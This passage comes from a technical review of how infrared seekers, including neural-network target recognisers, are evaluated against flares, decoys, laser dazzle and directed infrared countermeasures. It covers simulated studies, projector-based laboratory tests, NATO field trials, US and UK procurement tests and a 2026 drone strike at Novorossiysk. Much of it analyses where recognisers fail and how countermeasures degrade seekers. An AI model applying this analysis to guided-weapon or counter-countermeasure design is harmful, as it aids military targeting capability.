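Wu and colleagues' results also show that a loss of track is easy to misread. Their initial tracker placed the target within the permitted distance in only 38.9% of frames. When they let it search bright regions anywhere in the image instead of only near the last position, without changing how it described the target, the figure rose to 93.7%. Adding information about the target's structure raised it only to 95.2%, although the overlap with the true box improved more. Most of the original failures therefore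 came from searching in the wrong place after fast motion, not from mistaking a decoy for an aircraft.

### Learned recognisers from 2019 to 2026

In *YOLO-based Detection Technology for Aerial Infrared Targets* (2019), Qiu, Wang and colleagues were among the first to apply a modern detector to the problem. They argued that hand-designed features could not cover every situation in air combat, so a network should learn the features itself. They modified YOLOv2 and trained and tested it on simulated countermeasure images. Its precision (the share of detections that are correct) exceeded 99%, and its recall (the share of targets it detects) exceeded 96%.

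In 2021, a recogniser using a Bayesian network, which combines uncertain clues by the rules of probability, reached 90.73% on simulated images. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the clues as independent, scored 6.905 percentage points lower. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Air Target Recognition Algorithm based on Mixed Depth Features*, combined features from a convolutional network with hand-designed ones and reached 92.29%.

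The most informative comparison is Yang and colleagues' *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023), which tested their recogniser and four other methods on the same simulated engagements under 32 sets of conditions. Their recogniser learns image filters from examples and passes the result to a Bayesian classifier. The ranges below come from the paper, and the averages give each set of conditions equal weight.

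| Method | Recognition rate, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion of several features | 59–70% | 64% |
| Support vector machine | 76–83% | 80% |
| Naive Bayes | 80–87% | 84% |
| Tree-augmented Bayesian classifier | 83–98% | 92% |
| Convolutional inference network | 91–98% | 95% |

The network performs best, but the tree-augmented Bayesian classifier comes close, and beat it under 7 of the 32 sets of conditions. That classifier allows for some dependence between clues but is not a neural network, so most of the improvement over the fusion of several features did not require one. The network's clearest advantage is in its worst result, 91% compared with 83%, which may matter more to a weapon's designer than the average. None of the five methods is a centroid or correlation tracker of the kind that the earlier sections describe, so the table does not show how a network compares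 with those.

The overall figure for the network, 94.17%, needs a closer look. Yang and colleagues define the recognition rate as

P = N_right / (N_total + N_wrong)

where N_right is the number of correctly recognised aircraft, N_total the number of aircraft and N_wrong the number of decoys mistaken for aircraft. They report 23,589 recognised objects, "including 584 false alarms", in 24,465 images. The published rate results only if all 23,589 count as correct. If the 584 false alarms are among them, the formula gives 91.8%. The lead over the tree-augmented classifier, 3.11 points in the overall figures, may still hold if the same counting applied to both.

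Two later studies report gains over existing methods. Li and Peng (2024), in *Anti-jamming Recognition Algorithm of Infrared Target Based on Machine Vision*, added hand-designed features to YOLOv3 to make DFE-YOL-3. Luo, Ruan and Li (2026), in *Dual-IRDet*, combined MWIR and LWIR images in one detector because the two bands carry complementary information about aircraft and decoys. Their detector beat YOLOv7 by 3.3%. Measuring how much of this gain came from the second band would require comparing the same network with and without it.

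*SIM-AIR dataset and YOLO-KMM model* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real images rather than simulated ones, despite the dataset's name. The team filmed small civil drones in sun, cloud, snow and haze, using an LWIR camera mounted on a drone. The dataset has no flare scenes, but it shows how a current detector performs on tiny infrared targets.

| Recogniser | Test images | Score | Published comparison |
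|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, modified YOLOv2 | Simulated countermeasures | Precision above 99%, recall above 96% | 7.5% and 2% above YOLOv2 |
| Bayesian network, 2021 | Simulated air combat | Recognition rate 90.73% | 6.905 points above naive Bayes |
| Yang and colleagues, convolutional inference network | Simulated air combat | Recognition rate 94.17% | 3.11 points above the tree-augmented classifier |
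| Li and Peng, DFE-YOL-3 | Simulated air combat | Accuracy 94.38%, recall 93.62% | On average 5.68% and 4.10% above other methods |
| Luo and colleagues, Dual-IRDet | Simulated images in two bands | Average accuracy 81.8% | 3.3% above YOLOv7 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, YOLO-KMM | Real images of small drones | mAP50 88.2%, precision 94.0%, recall 74.3% | mAP50 7.8 points above YOLOv11 |

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

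The table's apparent decline in detector performance between 2019 and 2026 more plausibly reflects differences between the tests than worse detectors.

These scores come from different formulas. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 aircraft and also reports 50 decoys as aircraft. Its precision and recall are both 95%, but the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives 950/1,050, or 90.5%. The mAP50 averages precision over all possible score thresholds, whereas precision and recall describe the detector at one threshold. This is how YOLO-KMM can have an mAP50 of 88.2% and a recall of only 74.3%. At the chosen threshold it misses about a quarter of the drones, but at the lowest threshold it must find roughly 88% or more, with more false alarms.

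The mix of easy and hard frames matters at least as much. A detector that is right in 99% of frames without a flare near the aircraft and in 80% of frames with one would score 95% on a dataset in which a fifth of the frames have such a flare. The same detector would score 84% if the proportion were four fifths.

Only comparisons within a study are reasonably safe, with one possible exception. Naive Bayes averages 83.8% in Yang and colleagues' results, and the 2021 figures imply the same score, so these two studies probably used the same simulated engagements.

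### Where the errors fall

Every kind of algorithm performs worse when flares cover the aircraft. Wu and colleagues' own tracker did better than most of the others, but it drifted to a decoy that hid the main part of the aircraft. Li and Peng name covering and sticking together as the two effects that make detection inaccurate and unstable. TNO's tests with grey blocks suggest that a network can often recognise a vehicle from the part still visible, but a distant aircraft may have few recognisable parts even when uncovered.

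A related problem is that a flare that has just left the aircraft can merge with it into one bright shape in the image. A recogniser with only the classes "aircraft" and "flare" then has no correct label to assign. Zhang, Wei and colleagues therefore added a third class for an aircraft and a decoy that appear joined. This is sensible because a tracker that recognises the merged state could coast until the objects separate. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because a frame counts as correct if the recogniser identifies the merged shape, even though that label does not locate the aircraft within it.

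Qiu and colleagues report that their detector works accurately even when targets overlap. Their high overall scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a detector that was weak on overlapping targets could still score well if such cases were rare in the test set. A separate score for frames with overlapping targets would show whether the claim holds.

Small, distant targets are the third source of errors. Yang and colleagues found low recognition in the first dozen or so frames of approaches from the side, when the aircraft's shape was still indistinct. A deep network repeatedly reduces the resolution of the image as it extracts features, which *CCDNet* identifies as a danger to small infrared targets. Drones in SIM-AIR average 11.2 by 6.6 pixels, so after a sixteenfold reduction the average drone is smaller than one cell of the feature grid.

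Yang and colleagues also found many false alarms at short range in side-on approaches, where the decoys could resemble the aircraft's shape, so recognition does not improve steadily as the missile gets closer. A network that relies on shape is vulnerable to false shapes, much as the road-scene detectors were to laser stripes.

A centroid tracker would make different errors, because its aim point shifts as soon as a bright flare enters the gate. A learned recogniser can treat the flare and the aircraft as individual objects, so it should do well while they are clearly separate. It should make most of its errors when the two overlap or when the aircraft is too small to show its shape. The simulated results fit this expectation, but none of these studies compared a network with a centroid tracker to confirm it.

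### From correct frames to a hit

A missile with a 94% recognition rate could still miss often, because the rate does not show when the errors occur.

Per-frame accuracy does not show how errors are distributed over time. In a ten-second approach at 30 frames per second, a recogniser that is wrong in every frame of the last half-second and right in all the others makes 15 errors and scores 95%. It would get the same score if the 15 errors were isolated frames spread over the whole approach, but those errors would have little effect on a tracker that coasts through single bad frames. Flares tend to cause consecutive errors, though in runs shorter than half a second, because a flare that covers the aircraft in one frame usually still covers it in the next.

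The time left after an error determines whether the missile can correct it. Suppose the missile has been steering towards a flare and would pass 30 metres from the aircraft when the recogniser finds the aircraft again. With constant sideways acceleration, closing a gap d in the remaining time t takes

a = 2d / t²

With five seconds left, the missile needs an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared to correct its course, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. With half a second left, it needs 240 metres per second squared, which is a hundred times as much and about 24 times gravity. This simple calculation ignores delays in the missile's response, which make late errors even worse.

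Early errors can also decide an engagement. If the seeker turns to follow a flare, the aircraft may leave the seeker's field of view, where even a perfect recogniser could not identify it. Open-loop tests miss this effect because their stored frames show the aircraft regardless of what the recogniser chose a moment earlier. The recogniser can therefore recover from errors in these tests that a real seeker might not recover from.

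The type of error matters too, because a tracker can coast through a missed detection but not a false one. Yang and colleagues' formula penalizes both almost equally. In a run of 1,000 aircraft images, a single error of either type lowers the score by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The number of frames also makes the results look more certain than they are. The 24,465 frames in Yang and colleagues' test come from 32 sets of conditions, or about 765 frames per set. If each set was a single simulated flight, the test contains only 32 engagements. Even if the missile had hit in all 32, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

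Researchers who have stored the output for each frame could learn much more about engagements without new simulations by finding the longest run of errors in each flight and the time left when it ended. To obtain a miss distance, they would have to let the network steer. Engineers have already developed an anti-ship tracker that uses machine learning inside a full engagement simulator, so the method exists. The aircraft studies in the table report recognition scores rather than miss distances.

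### Training and testing on the same generator

A network can learn any difference between aircraft and flares in its training images, including differences that exist only in the simulation. If the simulation program draws every flare with slightly too smooth an edge, the network can use that smoothness to identify flares. It then scores well on new images from the same program but may fail on real flares.

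Qiu and colleagues used simulated data for both training and testing. So did Yang and colleagues, although they varied the geometry. They report that the training flights covered all directions of approach in steps of 15 degrees, while the test used approaches at 10, 40, 100 and 160 degrees. These four angles are not in the training set, but each is 5 degrees from one that is. The test therefore shows that the network can interpolate between familiar views, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network would handle an unfamiliar aircraft or a new kind of flare.

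Hand-designed algorithms can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues simulated decoys with a single peak of brightness that falls off smoothly on all sides, and aircraft with several peaks. They designed their tracker around this difference and chose a distance measure that fits the decoy's simulated profile. That profile is plausible for a compact flare, but the tracker succeeds in a simulation that makes the same assumption it does. The experience with ShipIR/NTCS shows that a more accurate flare model can force a redesign.

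The problem can persist with real images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues randomly divided the SIM-AIR images into 2,800 for training, 800 for validation and 400 for testing. If neighbouring frames from one flight went to different groups, the test set contains near-copies of training images, as in the vehicle test by Safdar and colleagues. Assigning each flight to a single group would prevent this.

One precaution with simulated flares is to train the network on flares from one generator and test it on flares from another, built by a different team from different measurements. A large drop in the score would show that the network had learned features of the first generator. No drop would be encouraging but not conclusive, because both generators might share a simplification. Some researchers insert simulated targets into real infrared backgrounds, which makes the clutter realistic but leaves the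 flare and its overlap with the aircraft artificial.

### Measuring how hard a scene is

Scores from different datasets would be easier to interpret if researchers reported how difficult the scenes were. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (μ_t − μ_b) / σ_b

Here μ_t and μ_b are the average brightness of the target and the background, and σ_b is the standard deviation of the background. The printed formula takes the absolute value of the difference, but the reported ratios keep the sign. The ratio is 0.42 in cloud and 0.21 in sun, but −0.09 in haze and −0.30 in snow, where the drones look darker than their surroundings.

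Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat snow and haze as the two hard cases. This makes sense for haze, where the target hardly differs from the background. In snow, the contrast is larger than in sunshine but has the opposite sign, with the drone darker than the background. A centroid tracker that detects bright pixels would miss a dark drone, while a network trained on enough dark drones could find it by its contrast. A single measure of difficulty therefore cannot rank scenes for both algorithms.

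The ratio can also mislead when a flare is in the scene, because a flare far from the target can lower the ratio without changing the target's pixels. If the background has an average brightness of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the target has a brightness of 150, the ratio is 5. If a flare then saturates 2% of the background pixels at 255 units, the background's average rises to 103 and its standard deviation to 24, so the ratio drops to about 2. A detector that works on local features might still find the target as easily as before.

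In *Complexity Evaluation of Aerial Infrared Countermeasure Scenes*, Xie, Dong and colleagues (2025) survey complexity measures for three regions instead of relying on one number for the whole frame: the target, the target with its immediate surroundings, and the wider background. They examine how these measures relate to the performance of detection and tracking algorithms. Their work concerns drones, but the division also suits aircraft with flares. A flare in front of the aircraft changes the target region, one that has just separated changes the surroundings, and one at a distance changes only the wider background.

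Difficulty measures based on single frames don't capture timing. Two sequences can have the same average difficulty even if in one the flare briefly covers the aircraft early in the approach, and in the other it covers the aircraft for a long time just before the end. These sequences test a guided weapon very differently, so a useful description of a flare scene would also record how long the aircraft stays covered and how much flight time is left when it reappears.

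## Seeker hardware in the loop and outdoor trials

A simulated engagement closes the steering loop but only models the seeker's lens, detector and electronics. Engineers test the real parts by mounting a seeker in a laboratory and projecting a changing infrared scene into it, or by taking it outdoors to view real aircraft, ships, flares and lasers. Governments and manufacturers have published a fair amount about how they run these tests, but very little about how a learned recogniser performs in them.

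### A real seeker in a simulated flight

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer keeps track of the missile, the aircraft and any flares, and calculates what the seeker should see. A projector emits this picture as infrared radiation, and a collimator, a lens or mirror that makes the rays parallel, makes the scene appear far away. The seeker sits on a motorised motion table that turns it as the missile's body would turn in flight.

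The seeker then works as it would in a weapon. Its lens forms an image, its tracker finds an aim point, and its processor sends a steering command. The computer calculates how the missile would respond, turns the table and updates the scene. This cycle repeats until the missile passes the aircraft, then the computer reports the miss distance.

Testers can draw a flare into the projected scene, but laser glare is harder to simulate this way. The drawn glare already includes the tester's model of how the lens scatters light, and the real lens then scatters it again. Shining a real laser into the optics alongside the projected scene avoids this, because the seeker's own lens and detector produce the glare.

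Some laboratories skip the projector and feed computed images straight into the seeker's electronics. This also bypasses the lens and detector, where dazzle arises, so the result depends on the same optical models as a fully simulated test.

Real missile seekers are secret and hard to obtain, so laboratories also test surrogates. *Development of an infrared imaging seeker emulator for countermeasure studies* (Morin and Lessard, 1999) describes one from Canada's Defence Research Establishment Valcartier. It represented what was then the next generation of anti-aircraft missiles and was built mainly to study how flares and modulated jamming sources affect imaging seekers. An MWIR camera sat on a motorised gimbal, and processors analysed its images in real time and steered the gimbal. The team developed a tracking algorithm to reject false targets such as flares and evaluated it in a hardware-in-the-loop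 facility.

The emulator could run many different algorithms on the same hardware. A fair comparison between a classical tracker and a neural network requires this, because both must be tested with the same camera, gimbal and flares. Morin and Lessard also pointed out that an algorithm must be simple enough for the limited processor on board a missile. A network tested on a large laboratory computer may therefore perform better than any version that fits into a weapon.

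### What a projector reproduces badly

In an overview of infrared scene projection from about 2007, Bryant and Solomon describe two common designs. A resistor array is a grid of tiny suspended resistors, each of which glows when a current heats it. A micromirror projector reflects light from a single hot source off a grid of tilting mirrors, and produces shades of grey by rapidly switching each mirror on and off.

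Both designs are still on sale. Santa Barbara Infrared (SBIR) publishes the limits of a resistor array in *MIRAGE-H*, and Physical Sciences Inc. (PSI) publishes those of a micromirror device in *Infrared Scene Projector*. The table lists apparent temperatures, which are the temperatures at which an ideal emitter would look as bright as the projected pixel.

| Projector | Hottest pixel | Speed |
|---|---|---|
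| Resistor arrays, about 2007 (Bryant and Solomon) | 700–800 K in MWIR, 500–600 K in LWIR | A pixel takes about 5 milliseconds to brighten or fade |
| MIRAGE-H resistor array (SBIR) | 675 K in MWIR, 500 K in LWIR | 20–200 frames per second |
| Micromirror projectors, about 2007 (Bryant and Solomon) | About 800 K in MWIR, 400 K in LWIR | 200 frames per second with 256 shades, 30 with 2,048 |
| Micromirror projector (PSI) | Up to 1,800 K, waveband not specified | Up to 22,700 frames per second |

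Projectors most obviously fall short of real scenes in peak brightness. Bryant and Solomon wrote that countermeasures and engine exhausts were hotter than projectors could show, and expected projectors to reach 2,000 to 3,000 K soon. Between 3 and 5 micrometres, an ideal emitter at 2,000 K gives off about 48 times as much radiation as one at 675 K. An emitter at 1,800 K gives off only about a fifth less than one at 2,000 K, so the newer micromirror device would nearly close the gap if its 1,800 K figure holds in that band.

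For a centroid tracker, a tester can compensate for a dim projector by drawing the flare larger. The flare in the earlier example covered 10 pixels at 1,000 units. If the projector can reach only 250 units, a 40-pixel flare with the same centre has the same total weight and moves the aim point by the same amount. But a neural network receives an object with four times the area and without the glare that a very bright source would spread through the lens. The network might fail to recognise the object as a flare, or might distinguish it from an aircraft more easily than it could distinguish a real flare.

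Testers can also use lasers to add hot spots to the scene. Bryant and Solomon report apparent temperatures close to 3,000 K from lasers coupled to optical fibres. This makes a few points bright enough, but a laser emits a very narrow range of wavelengths, whereas a flare emits a broad one. Micromirror projectors also reproduce spectra poorly. Every pixel reflects the same source, so a cool aircraft and a hot flare have the same mix of wavelengths and differ only in brightness.

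This does not affect a centroid tracker that uses a single waveband. A detector that combines MWIR and LWIR images, such as Dual-IRDet, would lose one of its main clues or receive a false one, and so would an older seeker that compares two bands. Laboratories can combine one projector for each band, but then they have to align the projectors and match their brightness.

Slow pixels leave after-images. SBIR reports that a resistor takes 5 to 6.5 milliseconds to go from 10% to 90% of full output. At 200 frames per second, each frame lasts 5 milliseconds. If a pixel fades exponentially at the faster of the reported rates, it still has 11% of its brightness when the next frame starts. A flare of 1,000 units that has moved on would leave a ghost of about 110 units, slightly brighter than the 100-unit target in the earlier example.

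The ghost adds at most about a ninth to the flare's weight in a centroid calculation, which a tester can correct for. In an image given to a neural network, the ghost may form a bright tail between the aircraft and a flare that has just left it. Simulated tests suggest that networks already perform worst at this moment, when the two shapes merge.

Micromirror projectors can produce the wrong shades of grey if the seeker's exposure is shorter than the mirrors' switching cycle. A seeker that reads its rows one after another might record stripes. PSI describes its current device as flickerless, so a micromirror projector need not have this fault. Electrical crosstalk, which Bryant and Solomon put at 1 to 3% in resistor arrays, can add faint patterns around bright objects. A centroid tracker's threshold may remove these patterns, but a network also processes the pixels below that threshold.

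The projector's faults could thus make a network look either more or less vulnerable than it is. A tester can estimate their effect by projecting recorded images of real scenes without any countermeasure, filming the projection with the seeker, and running the network on both the originals and the filmed copies. If the network detects fewer targets in the copies, the test equipment caused the loss.

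### Captive seekers and real ships

Outdoor tests with captive seekers need no projector. In June 2016, ships from seven NATO countries took part in trials off Andøya in northern Norway. According to Allegrezza's *Final Analysis Report to NATO Above Water Warfare Capabilities Group* (2017), the US Naval Research Laboratory flew two seeker simulators under the wing of a Learjet. One represented an anti-ship missile and had an MWIR camera with 256 by 256 pixels, and the other had a visible-light television camera. Another infrared simulator stood on the shore. One aim of the trials was to evaluate decoys against imaging infrared seekers.

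The laboratory developed these simulators to represent both modern and future missiles, but they used a classical tracker. An experienced operator picked the target by hand. The software then set a brightness threshold from the clutter in several gates around the target, used it to convert the image to black and white, and aimed at the centroid of the white area. It used the result to calculate the next gate and turn the gimbal. This is the binary centroid tracker described earlier, so once a decoy exceeded the threshold, its size would matter more than its brightness.

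Such a test only partly closes the loop. The gimbal follows the tracker's output, so a decoy can pull the camera away from the ship, but the jet does not steer towards the decoy as a missile would.

The recordings could still be useful for testing networks, because the simulators can save raw video that researchers can process again with other algorithms. A ship is also a better subject for a shape-based recogniser than a distant aircraft. The infrared camera had fields of view of 7 and 3 degrees, so a frigate 120 metres long, seen from the side at 10 kilometres, would span about 25 pixels in the wider view and 59 in the narrower one. Researchers could run a neural detector on old decoy runs and compare it with the centroid tracker on real infrared images, though the network could not control where the camera pointed.

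### Outdoor dazzle trials

In October 2018, the NATO research group SET-249 tested laser dazzle at Oberjettenberg in the German Alps, where a cable car let the group place sensors high above the base station. *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios* (Eberle, Kinerk et al., 2019) describes four sets of measurements along the slanted path between the station and the sensors.

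For one of them, the group put one camera inside an aircraft canopy and another outside it. The canopy had been used on an aircraft, and it substantially changed the dazzle pattern in the camera behind it. A seeker also sits behind a window, so this result supports the earlier expectation that a worn window scatters more laser light than models of a clean lens account for.

The group also dazzled visible-light cameras, including one with a fisheye lens, a type common on very small drones. The dazzled area grew with irradiance, and dazzle was effective at a few microwatts per square centimetre. Ritt's bench data show the same order of magnitude, although the cameras differed. A fisheye lens keeps a laser in view over a wide range of angles, so a drone would have to turn further to escape the glare.

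The other two sets of measurements covered a device that records laser exposures on aircraft and several sensors hardened against dazzle. None of the four sets included a learned recogniser. SET-249's background was in laser threats and the effects of dazzle on human vision, so the dazzled area was a natural measure for it. An earlier NATO group, SET-198, came closer to testing recognition. Eberle and Forster (2016), in *Visible laser dazzle*, report that the group combined automatic character recognition with laboratory and field tests on sensors and people, and studied the effects of laser wavelength, laser power and camera type.

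The Belgian Royal Military Academy's 2024 study is closer to the use of drones as weapons. Goyvaerts and colleagues aimed a green laser at commercially available drones in the laboratory and outdoors, in surveillance, attack and obstacle-avoidance scenarios. In the field, they mounted the laser on a hand-held weapon frame or on a tripod that a person steered by hand using a camera. The study was part of the academy's *LaserID* project, which ran from April 2021 to March 2025, and Goyvaerts and colleagues list first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by live video from the drone, among its subjects.

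The first results pointed to a potential vulnerability in the drones, but they do not measure the failure of a learned target recogniser. The pilot of a first-person-view drone recognises the target and can use memory of the scene when part of the picture disappears. Collision avoidance is automatic, but it estimates the distance to a surface rather than identifying the object. Under dazzle, the drone might stop for an obstacle that does not exist or fly into one that the system has missed, but neither error shows how a target detector would behave. Some commercial systems may use neural networks for collision avoidance, but a test of the complete drone cannot separate the network's errors from those of the camera and flight controls.

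Hand-held aiming also makes the light reaching the camera uneven. An aiming error of half a degree moves the beam 0.9 metres sideways at 100 metres and 4.4 metres at 500 metres. The camera may therefore receive flashes instead of steady light, which gives a tracker some clear frames. Because two runs with the same laser can differ considerably, a test comparing algorithms should record the light reaching the drone in every frame.

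### How armed forces test DIRCM

The public record on DIRCM comes mainly from tests that support purchasing decisions. These tests have to cover a sequence of events: the aircraft detects a missile, the turret points at it, the laser reaches the seeker, and the missile misses. Testers usually examine parts of the sequence separately.

| Test | Real parts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning stimulator: a source on the ground imitates a missile's exhaust plume | Aircraft, warning sensors, turret and laser | A missile seeker; instruments measure the laser light that arrives |
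| Captive seeker: a seeker on a van or aircraft views the protected aircraft | Seeker, aircraft, countermeasure and atmosphere | The missile's rapid approach |
| Hardware in the loop | Missile seeker or its signal processor | The aircraft in flight and the atmosphere |
| Live missile fired at a jammer on a stand or cable | Missile, jammer and atmosphere | The aircraft's own flight, and enough missiles for many repetitions |

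The US Army's Common Infrared Countermeasure (CIRCM), a laser jammer mainly for helicopters, went through all these kinds of tests except perhaps the one with captive seekers. *CIRCM*, by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), summarises the tests for fiscal year 2018. From November 2017 to August 2018, the Army ran closed-loop simulations with actual threat missile hardware at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A laboratory at China Lake, California, that works with the signal processors of threat missiles tested the laser with and without flares. The Army also flew CIRCM against missile simulators and fired live missiles at jammer hardware not installed in an aircraft.

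According to DOT&E, the system generally performed as intended and its lasers jammed effectively. It was required to average 214 hours between operational failures. It averaged 115, but over too few flight hours to judge its reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, an average of 115 hours corresponds to a 91% chance of completing an 11-hour mission, compared with the required 95%.

Inside Defense reports a further series of live shots at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, with CIRCM mounted on an aircraft hung from an aerial cable. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, said the tests included both single and multiple missiles. In early fiscal year 2005, similar cable-range tests revealed performance deficiencies in ATIRCM, an older Army laser jammer, and the Army stopped developmental testing of the system.

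CIRCM's initial operational test in 2019 covered foliage, mountains, snow, coastal areas and cities. DOT&E's *CIRCM* entry for fiscal year 2020 calls the system effective against shoulder-fired and vehicle-launched infrared missiles. It also reports that electromagnetic interference from the helicopter made the jammer's tracker jitter, which could reduce the laser power on the missile. A laboratory seeker test could easily miss this fault because the aircraft causes it. A jittering beam might also dazzle an imaging seeker intermittently.

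The detailed CIRCM results are classified. The public entries do not give miss distances or name the missiles, so readers cannot tell whether any of the missiles used an imaging seeker, let alone a learned recogniser. Many shoulder-fired missiles have older seekers that form no image, and success against those is weak evidence that CIRCM would work against a neural network.

British results have similar gaps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New air defence laser engages multiple missiles at once* (2024) reports that a DIRCM system defeated "100% of threats" at the Vidsel range in Sweden, where testers fired several heat-seeking missiles simultaneously. It does not give the number of shots, so the percentage could come from three missiles or thirty. Scott's *UK demonstrates new infrared countermeasures capability* adds that the equipment was in a box on a six-axis motion platform, not on an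 aircraft. Airforce Technology's *Mysis DIRCM* reports that, according to an initial assessment of an earlier trial, the same jammer defeated first-, second- and third-generation shoulder-fired missiles. Imaging seekers usually count as the fourth generation.

The US Center for Countermeasures supplies equipment for many American tests. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)* lists 32 test events in fiscal year 2024, including flights in which the center measured CIRCM's laser energy to support the claim that the system can counter infrared missiles. Whether the measurements support that claim depends on the seeker, because more energy should help to jam a reticle seeker but could also make the aircraft easier to find for an imaging seeker that can home on the jamming.

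Captive seekers provide more direct evidence. DOT&E reports that in a test of new flare sequences, the center used a van with four infrared seekers that reacted to what they detected while two types of special-operations helicopter released flares. Another test measured the DAIRCM jammer against static seekers. DOT&E writes that the sponsor used the data to adjust the jamming signal, which then worked better against those seekers. Such adjustments are a normal part of development, but the improvement does not show how the jammer would perform against other seekers. Seekers that the developers had not used for the adjustment would provide a better test.

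### Turbulence and seeker identification

Air of uneven temperature bends and breaks up a laser beam, so the light reaching a seeker flickers. *Investigation of the influence of optical turbulence on DIRCM laser's jamming effectiveness* (2021) models this effect with wave optics, including turbulence from the aircraft's exhaust. According to the paper, fluctuations in the beam may greatly reduce the effective strength of the jamming relative to the aircraft's own signal.

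Turbulence can also change quickly. During a field trial near Toulouse in October 2022, the refractive-index parameter usually used to measure its strength varied by a factor of about 600. Bench tests with a steady beam do not reproduce the gaps in dazzle that turbulence causes. If scatter determines the size of the dazzle spot, and its area grows with irradiance to the power 1.08 as calculated earlier, cutting the irradiance to a quarter shrinks the area to about 22% of its original value. A detector might find the target again during such a gap, but a correlation tracker might not if it has already updated its template from dazzled frames.

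Işıklı, Bor and colleagues (2024) study a different use of neural networks in *The influence of optical turbulence on closed-loop DIRCM identification performance*. Unlike an open-loop DIRCM system, a closed-loop system adapts its jamming to the particular missile. It identifies the seeker from the laser light that the seeker's optics reflect back, then chooses the jamming signal accordingly. Turbulence distorts the light on the way out and again on the way back.

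The team created a dataset with different seeker spin and carrier frequencies, turbulence levels and ranges, then trained neural networks to identify the seeker. These networks help the defender, so their accuracy is not evidence about a missile's learned recogniser. The method also relies on the modulation that a spinning seeker adds to the reflected light. A staring array has no reticle to produce it, so the networks would need another cue. Even correctly identifying the hardware would not reveal which recognition software the missile was running.

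### Limits of range testing

Eye safety restricts where testers can point a laser and how strong it can be. In an outdoor experiment with car drivers, Steinvall, Sandberg and colleagues (*Laser dazzling impacts on car driver performance*, 2013) kept a green laser to at most half the maximum permissible exposure at the eye. The maximum permissible exposure for a quarter-second glance into a visible beam is about 2.5 milliwatts per square centimetre, hundreds of times the level that dazzled the cameras in the SET-249 campaign.

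The main problem in a moderate dazzle test is therefore keeping people out of the stronger part of the beam, nearer the laser than the camera is, and out of its path beyond the target. A beam that delivers 3 microwatts per square centimetre at 1,000 metres delivers 400 times as much, or 1.2 milliwatts per square centimetre, at 50 metres if it spreads in proportion to distance. Covering most of an image would take a much stronger beam, and trials with such beams require larger closed areas. Infrared jammers are harder to test safely because people cannot see the beam and so do not blink or turn away. *Laser Dazzler Effects and Applications* (2023), a US military briefing from the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, lists laser safety review boards among the regulatory considerations.

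Each live missile can fly only once, which limits the number of test runs, and the missiles available may not represent the threat. Models extend these tests to other conditions, but DOT&E reports that existing models of missile flight are based on limited static tests and live firings at low angles. The Center for Countermeasures planned to collect missile signatures at high angles with a target simulator on a balloon, but two preliminary events in 2024 showed that the balloon concept was not feasible.

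Secrecy is a greater obstacle with learned recognisers than with older seekers. An engineer who obtains a reticle seeker can measure how its disc and electronics respond to light. A neural network's behaviour depends on its learned parameters, and in TNO's tests further training alone changed how lost pixels affected a network. A test range would therefore need several surrogate networks.

The atmosphere makes separate runs hard to compare. Testers can partly solve this by sending video from one camera to a centroid tracker, a correlation tracker and a neural detector at the same time, so that all three process images with the same turbulence, glare and target motion. Only one of them can steer the gimbal, so testers would have to repeat the run with each in control to learn how its errors build up.

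The Royal Military Academy's *Mid-IR Laser Countermeasures Optronics Bench* describes a flexible Belgian set-up for developing laser countermeasures against current and future imaging seekers. In the United States, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live tests cannot cover all combat scenarios and calls for validated simulations to extend the tests. It also calls for sustained investment so that test ranges can imitate enemy systems that use new technologies, including AI.

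## Reports from combat and deployed systems

In combat, countermeasures face weapons that the defender did not build and usually could not inspect. No test range fully reproduces this, but nobody controls or measures the conditions in combat. Film of an attack can show that lasers were firing and that a drone reached a ship, but not how much laser light entered the drone's lens or whether the drone needed its camera.

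Official statements can be wrong even on basic facts. On 6 April 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit a frigate in the Russian Black Sea port of Novorossiysk. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, identified the ship as the Admiral Grigorovich. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Frigate Struck by Ukrainian Drone in Port of Novorossiysk* (2026), outside analysts thought it was the Admiral Makarov or the Admiral Essen. Hromadske's *Ukrainian drones strike Russian Kalibr-carrying frigate in Novorossiysk* reports that Brovdi later said it was the Makarov.

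Satellite images are a better check on damage. The Insider's *Ukraine says it hit three Russian warships in Novorossiysk* (2026) includes images of three damaged vessels after a strike in September, though the ships' names are only "believed to be" correct. Satellite images taken after an attack also can't show whether a dazzler was used.

### The strike at Novorossiysk

The best-documented combat use of what appear to be dazzlers against a drone took place in the same port on the night of 22–23 May 2026. The fullest account, *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* in the specialist newsletter Laser Wars, describes a 40-second film shot from a vessel in the harbour. In the film, a Ukrainian drone flies low over foggy water towards a Russian warship. Tracer fire rises and blue beams sweep towards the drone, but it still hits its target. Exilenova+, a channel that tracks the war, published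 the film on 28 May.

Ukrainian authorities disagreed about which ship the drone had hit. *Ukrainian forces strike Russian frigate Admiral Essen in Novorossiysk once again* (Konyk, 2026) reports that Brovdi named the frigate Admiral Essen and said the drones had also struck a missile-carrying hovercraft. A day later, the General Staff named the patrol ship Pytlivyi. Militarnyi's *The Only Project 1135M Ship in Black Sea Was Hit in Novorossiysk* (2026) reports that an outside analyst who studied the drone's footage also concluded that it showed a ship of the Pytlivyi's type. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Claims Attack on Russian Frigate Admiral Essen* (2026) calls the released footage inconclusive.

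None of these three news reports mentions lasers, and apparently no official statement from either side does. *Star Wars* (Shpitz, 2026), a Hebrew article on a general Israeli news site, does mention the beams and also describes them as a failure. It seems to rely on the same kind of footage, so it adds little independent confirmation.

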